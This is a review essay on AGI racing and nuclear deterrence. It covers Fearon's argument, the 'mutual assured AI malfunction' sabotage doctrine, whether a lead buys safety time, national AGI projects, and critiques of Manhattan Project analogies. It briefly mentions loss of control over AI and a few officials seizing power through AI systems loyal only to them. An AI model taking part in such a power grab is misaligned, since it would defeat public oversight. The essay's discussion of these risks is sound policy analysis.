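The risk of preventive war depends partly on whether AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another. Fearon thinks it would not. To escape retaliation, the country with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers, in an operation that involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse. The opponent could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even if the country with AGI built a perfect missile shield, the opponent could smuggle bombs in.

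Fearon compares ordinary wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea is poor and weak, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. By the same logic, a country that became enormously rich through AGI still could not safely conquer a nuclear rival.

If Fearon is right, coming second is much less dangerous than advocates of racing think, which would weaken the case for racing. It would also weaken the prediction in *The Manhattan Trap*, because a rival has less reason to attack a leader that cannot dominate it.

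Rendall and colleagues answer that a government that wrongly fears losing its deterrent can still be quick to fire in a crisis. They also doubt that people can predict what a superintelligence could do, any more than gorillas could predict how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but as Fearon points out, it gives policymakers little to plan with, because no defence would be worth building if AI could do anything.

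His argument leaves some first-mover advantage in place. Nuclear weapons protect only the countries that have them and their allies, and he accepts that better targeting could help China attack Taiwan. He also expects AGI to make biological weapons and mass propaganda easier for small groups, threats that a nuclear arsenal cannot deter. He says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own goals.

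### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that rivals would act to stop any one country from dominating them. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a country that came close to superintelligence would face secret sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. If every government knew this, none would try to gain dominance this way.

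The Allied attacks on German heavy water are a partial precedent for attacking data centres, which today are also scarce and needed by the other side. But researchers also make progress by finding more efficient methods, which an attack can't destroy, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think developers may eventually be able to surpass today's best models without huge data centres. In that case, deterrence would delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

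Barnett and Scher add that the arrangement requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but open enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere. If AI made computer systems much easier to defend, rivals could interfere only with missile strikes. A government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret superintelligence project might then attack a nuclear power.

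Supporters can make the more modest argument that even temporary deterrence could give researchers and diplomats useful time, and that an unrestrained race carries its own danger of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept both points and say they can't determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to end in a nuclear exchange.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for racing is that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to do extra work on making superintelligence do what its makers intend. It could then negotiate safety rules with its rivals from a position of strength. This would work only if the country knows how far ahead it is, is willing to give up some of its lead, and can solve the safety problem in the time available.

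The American government is poorly placed to meet the first condition. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead as an open research question, and theft could erase the lead overnight. A developer that estimates its lead at six months, but could be off by four, can safely spend only two months of it.

Those ahead in a technology race have sometimes, but not always, been willing to give up some of their lead to reduce risk. In November 1944 the Alsos mission concluded that Germany had no bomb, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down. NASA paused after the Apollo 1 fire, and AI companies paused some work in 2026, but in each case something had already gone wrong. Slowing down is harder when a danger has not yet caused an accident. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control"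 if the alternative were to fall behind.

Nobody knows whether the safety problem would be solved in time. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that its difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". A lead helps only if the safety work still unfinished at the end could be completed within that lead. A six-month lead would be almost useless if the problem needed ten years of work, and unnecessary if the work would be finished anyway.

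The argument for a lead also depends on how the leader got ahead. It works well in a hypothetical case where a country could reach AGI in five years at a careful pace or in two and a half by racing, and its rival will get there in three and a half years regardless. Racing gives the country a one-year lead, which it can use for safety work with very advanced systems to study. If it doesn't race, its rival finishes first.

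Now suppose the rival would also have taken five years and hurried only because the first country did. Even if the leader uses its whole lead for safety work, the race leaves three and a half years for that work instead of five. The extra year with advanced systems might be worth more than an ordinary one, but it would have to make up for a year and a half of lost time, including time for laws and treaties. So the argument depends heavily on whether the rival would race anyway, and there is no good public evidence that China has a national programme to reach AGI first.

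### Would government control make AGI safer?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should bring AGI development under its own control, but her report describes what the government might gain. It could protect models better, since a RAND study she cites found that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. A single project would also end the race between American companies. She suggests that it could report dangers quickly by adapting an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

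Barnett and Scher rated the dangers of four possible paths. "Lock-in" means that a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies, lightly regulated | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

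These are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher work for an institute that favours a halt. But the first two rows show a clear trade-off, in which a national project would make it harder for criminals and terrorists to get dangerous models but would increase the risk of war and lasting tyranny. It would not by itself make AI easier to control.

A government project makes war more likely because it looks more threatening to a rival than a company does. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to plan from the start for military threats and sabotage, and for how to use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She concedes that this may be impossible, and thinks the project should turn to diplomacy if it is.

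Concentrated power is also a danger at home. Fearon's chapter in the RAND collection cites work by Tom Davidson and others on how a few officials or executives could seize power using a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. He adds that if AGI really gave its owner godlike powers, no safeguards could make even one's own government trustworthy. A president determined to seize power might ignore the oversight board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

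Government ownership has not reliably made earlier programmes careful. NASA and Mayak were both state projects, but Mayak dumped waste in secret, while NASA's fire was public and outside scrutiny helped make the agency cautious. A secret AGI project would lose much of that scrutiny. It might still be safer than several companies racing each other if its leaders used the lack of domestic competitors to slow down. If they raced China faster instead, the main benefit would be better protection against theft and misuse.

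### Two critiques of nuclear analogies

Two essays from autumn 2026 question whether people should look to nuclear weapons for guidance on AI. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that writers have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy, and wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

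Gibbons does find one part of the comparison useful. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Many people are uncomfortable with one person having either power. But a launch kills directly within the hour, whereas a released model does harm later, through people who misuse it. Controlling who decides on a release is therefore not enough if anyone can use or alter the model afterwards. Her point about sole authority also counts against a centralised project, which could put the most powerful AI under the same person who controls the nuclear weapons.

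Adam Tooze (2026), an economic historian, criticises the comparison in a *Financial Times* column whose title in Arabic translation means "AI is not the new Manhattan Project". He thinks the comparison appeals to politicians because it sounds urgent and grave but also reassures them by recalling brilliant scientists who helped defeat fascism. He points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. The fear of human extinction came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

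Tooze's main objection is that AI is funded differently from the Manhattan Project, which was a model of state industrial policy. AI grew out of search engines and online advertising, and technology companies first paid for it from their own cash but now depend increasingly on Wall Street. It is therefore run by executives with large conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, others immediately suspected them of trying to protect their market position.

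This is a strong argument against using the Manhattan Project to predict who will lead AI development or how they will pay for it. It is a weaker argument against using the project to study why governments hurry, since fear of a rival can motivate officials regardless of who owns the laboratories. Tooze also describes a similarity. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and much of it went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed so the money would continue.
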